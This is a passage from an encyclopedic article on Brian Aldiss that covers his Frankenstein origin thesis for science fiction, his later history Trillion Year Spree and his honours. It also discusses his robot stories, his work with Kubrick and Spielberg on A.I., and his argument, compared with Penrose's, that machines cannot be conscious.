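The second premise concerns evolution. In *Zoonomia* (1794–96), the physician and poet Erasmus Darwin, Charles Darwin's grandfather, argued that living things had changed over an immense period of time. Anyone who took this seriously could no longer rely on Genesis to explain what a human being was, which is why the definition includes the word "search".

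The third premise is that the Gothic romance had room for such questions, while the realistic novel of society did not. Gothic romance was a popular kind of fiction, beginning with Horace Walpole's *The Castle of Otranto* in the 1760s, that relied on suspense, remote settings and horrifying revelations. Aldiss argued that science fiction kept these conventions, including the hero's descent into a dark place to look for a secret. It replaced the cruel father and the seducing monk with the scientist and the alien, and old Italy with a distant planet.

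Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) combines the three. Victor Frankenstein gives up the alchemists he admired as a boy, studies modern science and builds a living creature out of corpses. Aldiss thought everything earlier, including Lucian of Samosata's second-century story of a voyage to the Moon, was related to science fiction as the great apes are related to humans.

### Objections and replies

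The most obvious objection is that other books came first. Margaret Cavendish published *The Blazing World*, about a journey to another world, in 1666. Aldiss and Wingrove mention her warmly in their introduction but don't argue the case against her there. Stableford (1995), in *Frankenstein and the Origins of Science Fiction*, considers two other candidates. He rules out the third book of *Gulliver's Travels* (1726) because Swift ridiculed scientists, whereas Shelley was willing to see the world as they did. He finds the other, Willem Bilderdijk's 1813 Dutch story about a balloonist who discovers a new planet, much less plausible than *Frankenstein* and much less influential, since nobody translated it into English until 1989.

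Freedman (2002), in *Hail Mary*, defends Aldiss more directly. He doubts that anyone can name an important text earlier than *Frankenstein* with all the main formal features of science fiction. His best evidence is the first sentence of the novel's preface, which Percy Shelley wrote in his wife's voice. It cites "Dr. Darwin" to support the view that the creation of the monster is "not of impossible occurrence", a claim that a ghost story would not need. Freedman also complains that critics who prefer a later starting date tend to make it true by definition, for example by insisting that the genre can't be older than its name. This is fair, but Aldiss did something similar. He admitted that he put the phrase about advanced knowledge in his definition partly to exclude Gilgamesh and the *Odyssey*.

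The Gothic half of the thesis is weaker. In *Out of the Gothic*, his 1987 review of the expanded edition, Shippey asked whether applying the word "Gothic" to the genre stretches it too far. Stableford goes further and denies that *Frankenstein* is a Gothic novel, because it has no sinister old buildings, evil conspiracies or apparitions. Aldiss answered that no genre is pure and that the Gothic is a way of writing. But he also traced the modern private eye and Stephen King back to the Gothic, so Gothic ancestry can't explain much about science fiction in particular.

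Shippey had another doubt, about Victor's remorse. Victor is horrified by what he has done, for seemingly pious reasons, and Shippey thought a real science-fiction writer wouldn't have given up on the experiment so quickly. H. G. Wells's Doctor Moreau dies for his work and never regrets it. However, the pious sentence Shippey quotes comes from the introduction Mary Shelley added in 1831, which Stableford thinks was almost certainly insincere, written by a widow who had to conform to convention. In Stableford's view, Victor recoils because Shelley began with a nightmare about a creator facing his creature and wanted to write a horror story. She made Victor a scientist to avoid the worn-out supernatural, and so invented science fiction "more or less by accident".

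If so, it is harder to connect the book to what came later. Stableford puts *Frankenstein* at least half a century ahead of its time, and a book with no immediate successors may not have founded a genre. Ellis, in *Fictions of science in Mary Shelley's 'Frankenstein'*, points out that the label only makes sense to readers who already know what to expect from science fiction, which Shelley could not have known. Kirkus Reviews complained in 1973 that the thesis never really imposed order on the genre.

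Aldiss replied that a history of science fiction should follow the interests of readers, who enjoy Thomas More as well as Burroughs, and need not worry about what each writer intended. He argued that a playwright who knew nothing about the history of drama would still have contributed to it. That is a good defence of the book as a guide, but it undermines his case against older candidates such as Lucian. He had accused other historians of "spurious continuity", of seeing influence between Lucian and later writers where there was none, but a lack of influence is no reason to exclude Lucian if a history should follow readers' interests.

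The thesis therefore needs some evidence that later science fiction descended from *Frankenstein*, and there is some. Isaac Asimov regarded the novel as the first forerunner of his robot stories, which he wrote partly in opposition to it. Wells's view is harder to reconcile with the thesis. In a passage that Aldiss and Wingrove quote, he said that his own innovation was to replace magic with "scientific patter", and he classed *Frankenstein* with the stories that used magic. They correct him in a footnote, and they're right about the novel, but it is still odd that the genre's greatest early writer didn't recognise it as the founding work.

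Aldiss's treatment of the American magazines angered fans more than any of this. Many regarded Hugo Gernsback, who launched *Amazing Stories* in 1926, as the father of the genre, but Aldiss thought Gernsback had done it more harm than good. He judged the fiction in the early magazines to be "almost without exception, unutterably poor" until about 1938, and told anyone who disagreed to go and read it. His verdict is hard to dispute as literary criticism but incomplete as history, because the magazines gave the genre its name and a regular audience, and they could do so even with bad stories.

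SF Encyclopedia calls Aldiss's thesis a pleasurable "myth of origin" that the facts don't quite support, but credits it with drawing attention to the early nineteenth century. Aldiss wasn't the first to connect Mary Shelley with science fiction, as Freedman notes, but he is largely responsible for how common the idea has become. His claim that *Frankenstein* is the earliest major work of science fiction has held up well, though his claim that the whole genre descends from the Gothic has not.

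### *Frankenstein Unbound* and *Trillion Year Spree*

After finishing the history, Aldiss wrote a novel to draw attention to Shelley's. In *Frankenstein Unbound* (1973), nuclear war in the twenty-first century has damaged space and time, and a retired American diplomat named Joe Bodenland slips back to Geneva in 1816 with his nuclear-powered car. He meets Byron and the Shelleys and has an affair with Mary. He also discovers that Victor Frankenstein and the monster are real and living nearby.

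Bodenland has read *Frankenstein* and tries to use his knowledge of the plot to save Justine, the servant who is about to hang for the monster's first murder, but he fails. When Percy Shelley predicts that machines will set people free, Bodenland tells him about a future in which people serve the machines. He comes to see the monster as an image of the society that produced him, a body without a spirit. The novel dramatises the argument of *Billion Year Spree* by having a man from the technological future confront the moment when, according to Aldiss, that future was first imagined in fiction. Bodenland shoots Frankenstein, and by the end he is behaving more like a machine than the monster and its mate, whom he hunts across the ice with a machine gun.

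Roger Corman filmed the novel in 1990, and Aldiss wrote a lighter sequel, *Dracula Unbound* (1991). Vector's *Speaking To The Mysterious Fears Of Our Nature* reprints the start of a speech he gave at a Bodleian Library event for a new edition of *Frankenstein*, where he was still exclaiming that a teenager had written it.

By the mid-1980s the history needed updating. Aldiss felt he couldn't look at the previous fifteen years with fresh eyes, so he brought in David Wingrove, a critic almost thirty years younger who had already co-written a study of his work. They rewrote each other's drafts so thoroughly that Aldiss found it hard to say who had written what. Slightly more than half of the updated book, *Trillion Year Spree*, covers the 1950s onwards. It was also meant for teaching, since universities had taken up science fiction after the first version appeared, as Aldiss had predicted.

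*Trillion Year Spree* kept the original's thesis and its attack on Gernsback. Aldiss said he had improved his definition by one word, but the 1973 version, as critics usually quote it, differs by two, with "man" instead of "mankind" and "mould" instead of "mode". He and Wingrove added the claim that a modern period of science fiction began with Frank Herbert's *Dune* in 1963–64, and that its best writers had become more skilled, possibly sacrificing new ideas. Publishers Weekly called the book arguably the best of the histories by people who also wrote science fiction. SF Encyclopedia considers the original more important and finds the expansion "somewhat diluted".

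### Honours

In 1978 the Science Fiction Research Association gave Aldiss its Pilgrim Award for contributions to the study of the genre. He said the award was mainly for *Billion Year Spree*. *Trillion Year Spree* won the 1987 Hugo for non-fiction, twenty-five years after his Hugo for the *Hothouse* stories.

His highest honour within the field was the Grand Master award, a lifetime award from SFWA, the American writers' association that also runs the Nebulas. According to SFWA's *Brian W. Aldiss*, the association conferred the award in 1999, making him its eighteenth Grand Master. He received it on 20 May 2000 at a banquet in New York, so some sources date the award to 1999 and others to 2000. SFWA's *1999 Nebula Awards* lists the banquet under 1999 because the Nebulas presented there were the 1999 ones, while SF Encyclopedia's *SFWA Grand Master Award* lists him under 2000, the year of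 presentation. SFWA's short biography of him has 1999 in the heading and 2000 in the text.

The first Grand Master was Robert Heinlein, whose story had provoked Aldiss into writing *Non-Stop*. In August 2000 Aldiss told Locus that he was lucky SFWA had such a short memory. He had spent years, and written two histories, "putting the so-called Old Guard in their place", he said, "and now I'm one of them!"

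The Science Fiction Hall of Fame inducted Aldiss in 2004. He became an Officer of the Order of the British Empire (OBE) in the Queen's Birthday Honours of June 2005, for services to literature.

In 2025, the centenary of his birth, a new Aldiss Award for worldbuilding went to Rogba Payne's *The Dance of Shadows*. Tasha Suri's *The Isle in the Silver Sea* won it in 2026. Harper Voyager also marked the centenary with *Hello Earth, Are You There?*, a selection of twenty-seven of his stories with an introduction by the novelist William Boyd. *The Short Story That Inspired AI The Movie*, a page on Aldiss's website, gives the book's publication date as 4 December 2025.

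## Robots, artificial children and his views on artificial intelligence

Two of Aldiss's best-known short stories, written about eleven years apart, are about machines built to serve people. In the first, the machines outlive nearly all their masters. In the second, a machine wants its owner to love it.

### "But Who Can Replace a Man?"

In "But Who Can Replace a Man?" (1958), people have been scarce for centuries and machines do the work. Each machine has a brain of a fixed class, from one (the best) to ten. A field-minder, a thirty-foot farm machine with a class-three brain, finishes a field and goes to the agricultural station for seed potatoes. The store is locked. The machine that unlocks it has had no orders because the radio station in the city has had none either. A small clerical machine called the penner concludes that the men must have broken down, since someone would quickly have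 replaced a broken machine.

The radio operator, a class-two brain, has heard from the city that everyone is dead. People exhausted the soil to feed a crowded world, and a poor diet killed them. The operator appoints itself leader because it has the best brain in the group, and a small party sets off to rule a city. On the way out they crush the unlocker, which has followed them without instructions. When they hear that the city's machines are fighting each other, they argue until their brain plates overheat, then head for the badlands. They abandon one companion in a crevice and later leave the penner behind when it falls and can't get up, though it protests that it has a class-three brain. In the mountains they find a naked, starving man. He tells them to get him food, and they reply, "Yes, Master".

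It's a good joke, because the machines have spent days talking about freedom and the man couldn't force them to do anything. They have learned rank, snobbery and conquest from their makers, but they drop any purpose of their own when given a direct order. Only the penner said it would be better if people never came back, and by this time it is lying on a hillside.

The obedience isn't reassuring, though. In the opening paragraph, the field-minder can tell that the land is exhausted and should lie fallow, but it ploughs because it has other orders. People starved because machines like this one obeyed, and a machine that could refuse an order might have done them more good.

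### "Super-Toys Last All Summer Long"

Christopher Evans, a scientist at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, was editing a Christmas issue of *Harper's Bazaar* and asked Aldiss for a story. Aldiss wrote "Super-Toys Last All Summer Long". His website dates it to 1967, but SF Encyclopedia gives December 1969, which matches what Aldiss told Locus.

Monica Swinton lives with three-year-old David in a windowless flat in a tower block, in a badly overcrowded world. A hologram makes the flat look like a house with a garden where it is always summer. She has tried to love David. He avoids her, but fills his desk with unfinished letters telling her how much he loves her. He asks his teddy bear, which is plainly a machine, how to tell what is real. Meanwhile Monica's husband Henry, who runs a company that makes synthetic life-forms, gives a speech to launch a serving-man with a computer in its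 skull.

Henry comes home to the good news that he and Monica have won the week's parenthood lottery and may conceive a child. Then they notice David and the bear watching through the window, and Henry asks whether David is malfunctioning. Monica says his "verbal communication center" is still giving trouble and he may have to go back to the factory. David, who has heard none of this, picks a rose to put on his pillow because it reminds him of Monica.

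The unfinished letters, which looked like the work of a child who couldn't find the words, may instead be the product of a faulty part. Aldiss never settles the question, but he describes David and the bear differently. The bear runs through a "program of possibilities", while David is frightened, fascinated and reminded of things. Donna Ross Hooley, in *What's Past is Prologue*, concludes that with David "somebody is home". Aldiss was more cautious in BBC News' *The mind behind AI* (2001). He said he had imagined an android programmed to believe that he was a real boy and that he loved his mother, and such a belief may not be the same as love.

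The story is hardest on the Swintons for never asking whether David's need for love is real. Someone built him to need a mother's love, and Henry gave him to a woman who wanted a different child. If the need is real, his makers created it with no plan for meeting it, and repairing his speech won't help. Hooley points out that readers expect the bear to do something dreadful, but the parents do it instead. She reports that in a version staged at a conference in 2000, Henry says they will sell David and keep the bear. In the printed story, he says only that they'll see how David does before the baby is born.

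Henry's speech also contains Aldiss's best prediction. Henry says the serving-man will always answer, however dull the conversation, and that later models will connect to a "World Data Network", so that everyone can have the equivalent of an Einstein at home and nobody need be lonely. This fairly describes modern chatbots and how companies have advertised them. Aldiss meant it as satire, since Henry's wife has spent the day alone with two of his machines.

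### Kubrick, Spielberg and the Blue Fairy

Stanley Kubrick rang Aldiss after finding a footnote praising him in *Billion Year Spree*. They first had lunch in July 1976, according to Aldiss's account in the Mail & Guardian. Kubrick chose "Super-Toys" from a book of stories Aldiss had sent him. Aldiss said it was too slight for a film, and Kubrick replied that he had made *2001: A Space Odyssey* from an equally short story by Arthur C. Clarke. Aldiss told Locus that the comparison didn't work, because Clarke's story looked outward and his own looked inward.

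According to Matthew Sweet's interview *Kubrick, Spielberg and me* (2001), Aldiss's contract with Kubrick would pay him $2 million if they were the only credited writers, and nothing if Kubrick brought in anyone else. It also barred him from using an agent or leaving the country while they were working. During a break he went to Florida and sent Kubrick a postcard, and Kubrick fired him.

Sources conflict on when Kubrick bought the story and when he fired Aldiss. Sweet and John Baxter's biography of Kubrick, excerpted in *Stanley Kubrick, Brian Aldiss and A.I.*, place the firing at the time of *The Shining*, which came out in 1980. But Hooley says Kubrick bought the story in 1982, as does *Brian Aldiss, Supertoys, and the Long Shadow of Kubrick's A.I.*, a summary by Aldiss's son Tim of a lecture by the Kubrick scholar Filippo Ulivieri. The novelist Ian Watson, who later worked on the script,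 recalls in *Plumbing Stanley Kubrick* that he understood Aldiss had been developing the story around 1982. Aldiss remembered five years of silence before Kubrick rang again in 1990, which would put the firing in about 1985. Kubrick was preparing *Full Metal Jacket* then, so Aldiss may have named the wrong film.

When they started again, Kubrick wanted a version of *Pinocchio*, in which David would search for the Blue Fairy and become a real boy. Aldiss thought that a science-fiction film should create a new myth rather than borrow an old one, and told Sweet, "I wanted to nuke the bloody Blue Fairy." He preferred a plot in which the Swintons throw David out and he ends up in Tin City, a kind of concentration camp where old robots work until they break. Kubrick was interested for a while, then called it "all shit" and brought back the fairy. When Aldiss insisted on taking a family holiday,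 Kubrick dropped him for good. Kubrick's assistant told Watson it was because Aldiss had been faxing "banal crap".

Aldiss did not always defend the original story, though he tended to present himself as its defender. According to Tim Aldiss's summary, one of Brian Aldiss's treatments was a spy plot involving Russian intelligence, while Kubrick kept returning to a robot boy's longing for his mother. *Kubrick, AI and the Problem of Pinocchio* describes a conflict Kubrick never resolved, between a scientific story in which humanity evolves into machines and a myth in which a machine becomes human. He set the film aside in 1996 and died in 1999.

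Steven Spielberg took over the film, and Aldiss wrote a sequel, "Supertoys When Winter Comes", which reached Spielberg through Kubrick's brother-in-law, Jan Harlan. Aldiss also sent Spielberg a letter of suggestions. Spielberg offered to buy one sentence of it for more than Aldiss usually got as an advance on a novel. Aldiss wrote a third story, "Supertoys in Other Seasons", around that sentence and sold Spielberg both new stories.

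*A.I. as Brian Aldiss Would Have It?* (Kelly, 2001) summarises the plots of the sequels. In the first, the Swintons' own child has died, and Monica loses her temper and tells David what he is. He sees that it is true when he looks at his bear's cracked plastic face. In the second, Henry, now ruined, rescues David from Throwaway Town, a dump for obsolete machines that sounds very like Tin City, and takes him to the factory for a better brain. There David meets a thousand copies of himself, which was the idea in the sentence. Kelly found the sequels delicate but not especially deep. Unlike in the original, one of the people responsible for David comes back for him, though only after losing everything else.

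*A.I. Artificial Intelligence* opened in 2001. In it, David finds his duplicates and the Blue Fairy, but she is a statue and can't change him. Aldiss's opinion of the film cooled over the years. At its release he told BBC News that it was "a brilliant piece of film" with an over-sympathetic ending, and told Sweet that Spielberg had put "a bit of sugar into Kubrick's wine". He wished some gloomy French director had filmed the stories as they were. In *Steven Spielberg steps into the breach*, recorded in 2014, he said he didn't think the film was very good. He may have been more polite in 2001 because he was talking to reporters in the weeks before the film opened. In 2014 he particularly disliked the flooding of New York, but Brian Aldiss's own 1990 treatment had included a drowned New York, according to Tim Aldiss's summary.

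### Robots as lonely people

Aldiss's most general statement about robots is "Robots: Low-Voltage Ontological Currents" (1982), his foreword to *The Mechanical God*, a book of critical essays edited by Thomas Dunn and Richard Erlich. The foreword begins, "Robots are just lonely people." He argued that readers generally hate aliens but pity robots, because a robot is a reflection of ourselves with something missing, which he called "ontological current", the current of being. The phrase comes from Oliver Sacks's *Awakenings*, about patients whom sleeping sickness had left motionless for decades until a drug revived them. Aldiss thought these patients could tell us what it is like to be a robot.

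The comparison is vivid but doesn't hold up. Sacks's patients could describe their emptiness because they had experienced it, whereas on Aldiss's account a robot experiences nothing. He was really describing people who feel like machines, and much of the essay is about them. Robots obey laws, so they would make ideal citizens, he wrote, "but only of a dead culture". His example from his own work was *The Eighty-Minute Hour* (1974), in which a vast computer complex governs the world after a third world war. One character explains that people accept it because it answers a human wish to repress their own humanity. (The novel isn't among his best. A New Zealand newspaper's review called the plot "almost non-existent".)

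Aldiss disliked stories in which robots are so likely to kill people that their makers must build in laws to prevent it. He thought readers would have to be paranoid to believe that "animated hunks of technology" could have sinister motives, by which he meant thinking and feeling as humans do. This was a dig at Isaac Asimov, whose three laws forbid a robot to harm people and require it to obey them and protect itself. In *Kepler's Error* (1996), an essay mostly about aliens, Aldiss credited Asimov with bringing order to fiction's rampaging robots, but said that the laws were really "directed at other sf writers". That is quite a shrewd comment on literary history, since the laws ended one tired plot and gave Asimov many better ones.

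The 1982 essay also discusses Walter Miller's story "I Made You" (1954), in which a man is trapped in a cave on the Moon by an automatic gun that he programmed himself. Damage has left the gun unable to tell friend from foe, and his pleading makes no difference. Aldiss wrote that the machine has no mercy, intelligence or emotion, and is implacable "simply because it is a stupid obedient robot". If so, a machine can be dangerous without sinister motives, and a person can fear one without being paranoid. People who worry about AI today mostly worry that systems will do harm by pursuing the wrong goal, rather than out of hatred.

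The essay is also hard to reconcile with "Super-Toys". Aldiss made an exception for androids, which he found frightening. He called them corpses that move and wrote, "Silicon chips they may have; love and hate they do not." David is an android, so by this rule he can't love Monica. Aldiss didn't mention the story, and it's hard to believe that he thought of David as a corpse.

Aldiss used intelligent machines mainly to describe people. He told Locus that as a small boy he could never please his mother, and that this was probably why he had written "Super-Toys", although he hadn't realised it at the time. He used the computer complex in *The Eighty-Minute Hour* to warn about people who would like someone else to do their living for them. When he did see danger in the machines themselves, in Miller's gun and his own field-minder, it came from their obedience. He showed much less interest in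 whether a machine might become too clever to control.

### Artificial consciousness

In August 2000 Aldiss told Locus that present-day machines would not achieve artificial intelligence. He and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose had agreed on this, he said, but the reasons he gave were his own. They can be set out as four steps:

- When people talk about artificial intelligence, they really mean artificial consciousness.
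- Nobody can produce consciousness artificially, at least until we understand the sources of our own.
- Consciousness is a joint creation of mind and body, "literally interwoven" with the body and the systems that support it.
- A robot has nothing of that sort, so it won't be conscious.

The opening step is the least convincing. Most people who build AI use "intelligence" to mean ability, and a machine could in principle do everything a person can do without experiencing any of it. Aldiss himself had separated the two in *Kepler's Error*, where he said his cat had a kind of consciousness but couldn't reason. His definition also means that almost no evidence could count against the claim. Machines have improved enormously since 2000, and by 2026 they can hold long conversations, write large programs and prove new theorems. None of this has settled whether any of them is conscious, and there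 is still no agreed test. So his prediction hasn't failed, but it would look very bad now if he had made it about intelligence in the ordinary sense.

Inventors often make things before they understand them, which counts against the claim that we must understand consciousness before we can make it. People bred animals long before they knew about genes, and built steam engines before they had a theory of heat. Evolution produced consciousness without understanding anything. Modern AI systems get most of their abilities from training, and their builders can't fully explain how they work. Without a theory of consciousness, though, we might make a conscious machine and not know it, which is more or less the situation the Swintons are in. This weaker claim is much easier to defend.

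The role of the body is better supported. Hunger, hormones, illness and drugs all change what people feel, and the patients in *Awakenings* are a dramatic example. But this shows only how consciousness works in the creatures known to have it. In *Kepler's Error* Aldiss had made fun of reasoning from a single example, comparing it to polar bears who assume the whole globe is full of polar bears. The same objection applies to anyone who says all consciousness must need a body because ours does. Even if it does need one, a future engineer might build a machine that has to maintain something like a metabolism. The last step can't rule that out, because it describes only the robots of 2000.

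Aldiss told BBC News that in the late 1960s there was a theory that the brain worked roughly like a computer and that dreams were a sign of it processing data, which made a programmed boy easy to imagine. Christopher Evans, who commissioned "Super-Toys", Aldiss's most famous story, was one of the theory's main advocates. By 2000 Aldiss no longer accepted the idea.

Penrose reached the same conclusion by a different route. Aaronson, in *Can computers become conscious?*, lists the ingredients of Penrose's argument as Gödel, quantum gravity, microtubules and uncomputability. Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose argued that human mathematicians can see that such statements are true, so their understanding can't come from following rules as a computer does. He proposed that the brain uses a physical process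 no computer could reproduce, the collapse of quantum states in microtubules, which are tiny protein tubes inside cells. He thought a future theory of quantum gravity would explain this collapse. Critics usually reply that mathematicians make mistakes and can't prove their own reasoning consistent any more than a machine can.

The two arguments lead to different conclusions about some machines. Penrose's would exclude an ordinary computer even if it ran a living body, but might allow a bodiless device that used the right physics. Aldiss's would allow the first and exclude the second. He admitted to Locus that he didn't understand a lot of Penrose's theories, so his agreement with Penrose adds little evidence for his own view.

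Aldiss and Roger Penrose met because Penrose bought Aldiss's house. After they had dinner together, Aldiss woke at four in the morning from a dream about Mars and wrote a five-page synopsis, which became their novel *White Mars* (1999). In the novel, the consortium that runs transport to Mars collapses in a corruption scandal and brings down Earth's economy, stranding about six thousand people on Mars. Guided by Tom Jefferies, they try to build a fair society through long public debates about work, religion, sex and punishment. The novel also argues against terraforming, or remaking a planet to resemble Earth. The blogger valashain, in *GMRC Review*, reads it as a reply to Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy, in which Mars is terraformed.

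The novel approaches human consciousness through physics. Scientists on Mars are hunting for the Omega Smudge, a quantum entity that may explain why particles have mass and perhaps how consciousness arises. The novel assumes that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva will fail to find an ordinary particle that explains mass, but the collider found the Higgs boson in 2012. Physics World's *Literate physicist gets taste for fiction* reports that Aldiss did nearly all the writing, except for most of the eleventh chapter, which has the hardest science. Penrose enjoyed a private joke in the character Thorgeson, whose views on consciousness are much like Penrose's own and are out of date in the novel.

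Reviewers of *White Mars* thought its ideas better than its fiction. Kirkus Reviews (2000) found the novel provocative but not gripping, and Publishers Weekly (2000) called it "largely unsuccessful" and its characters "scarcely human". Valashain could follow most of the physics but not the explanation of how it was supposed to produce a mind.
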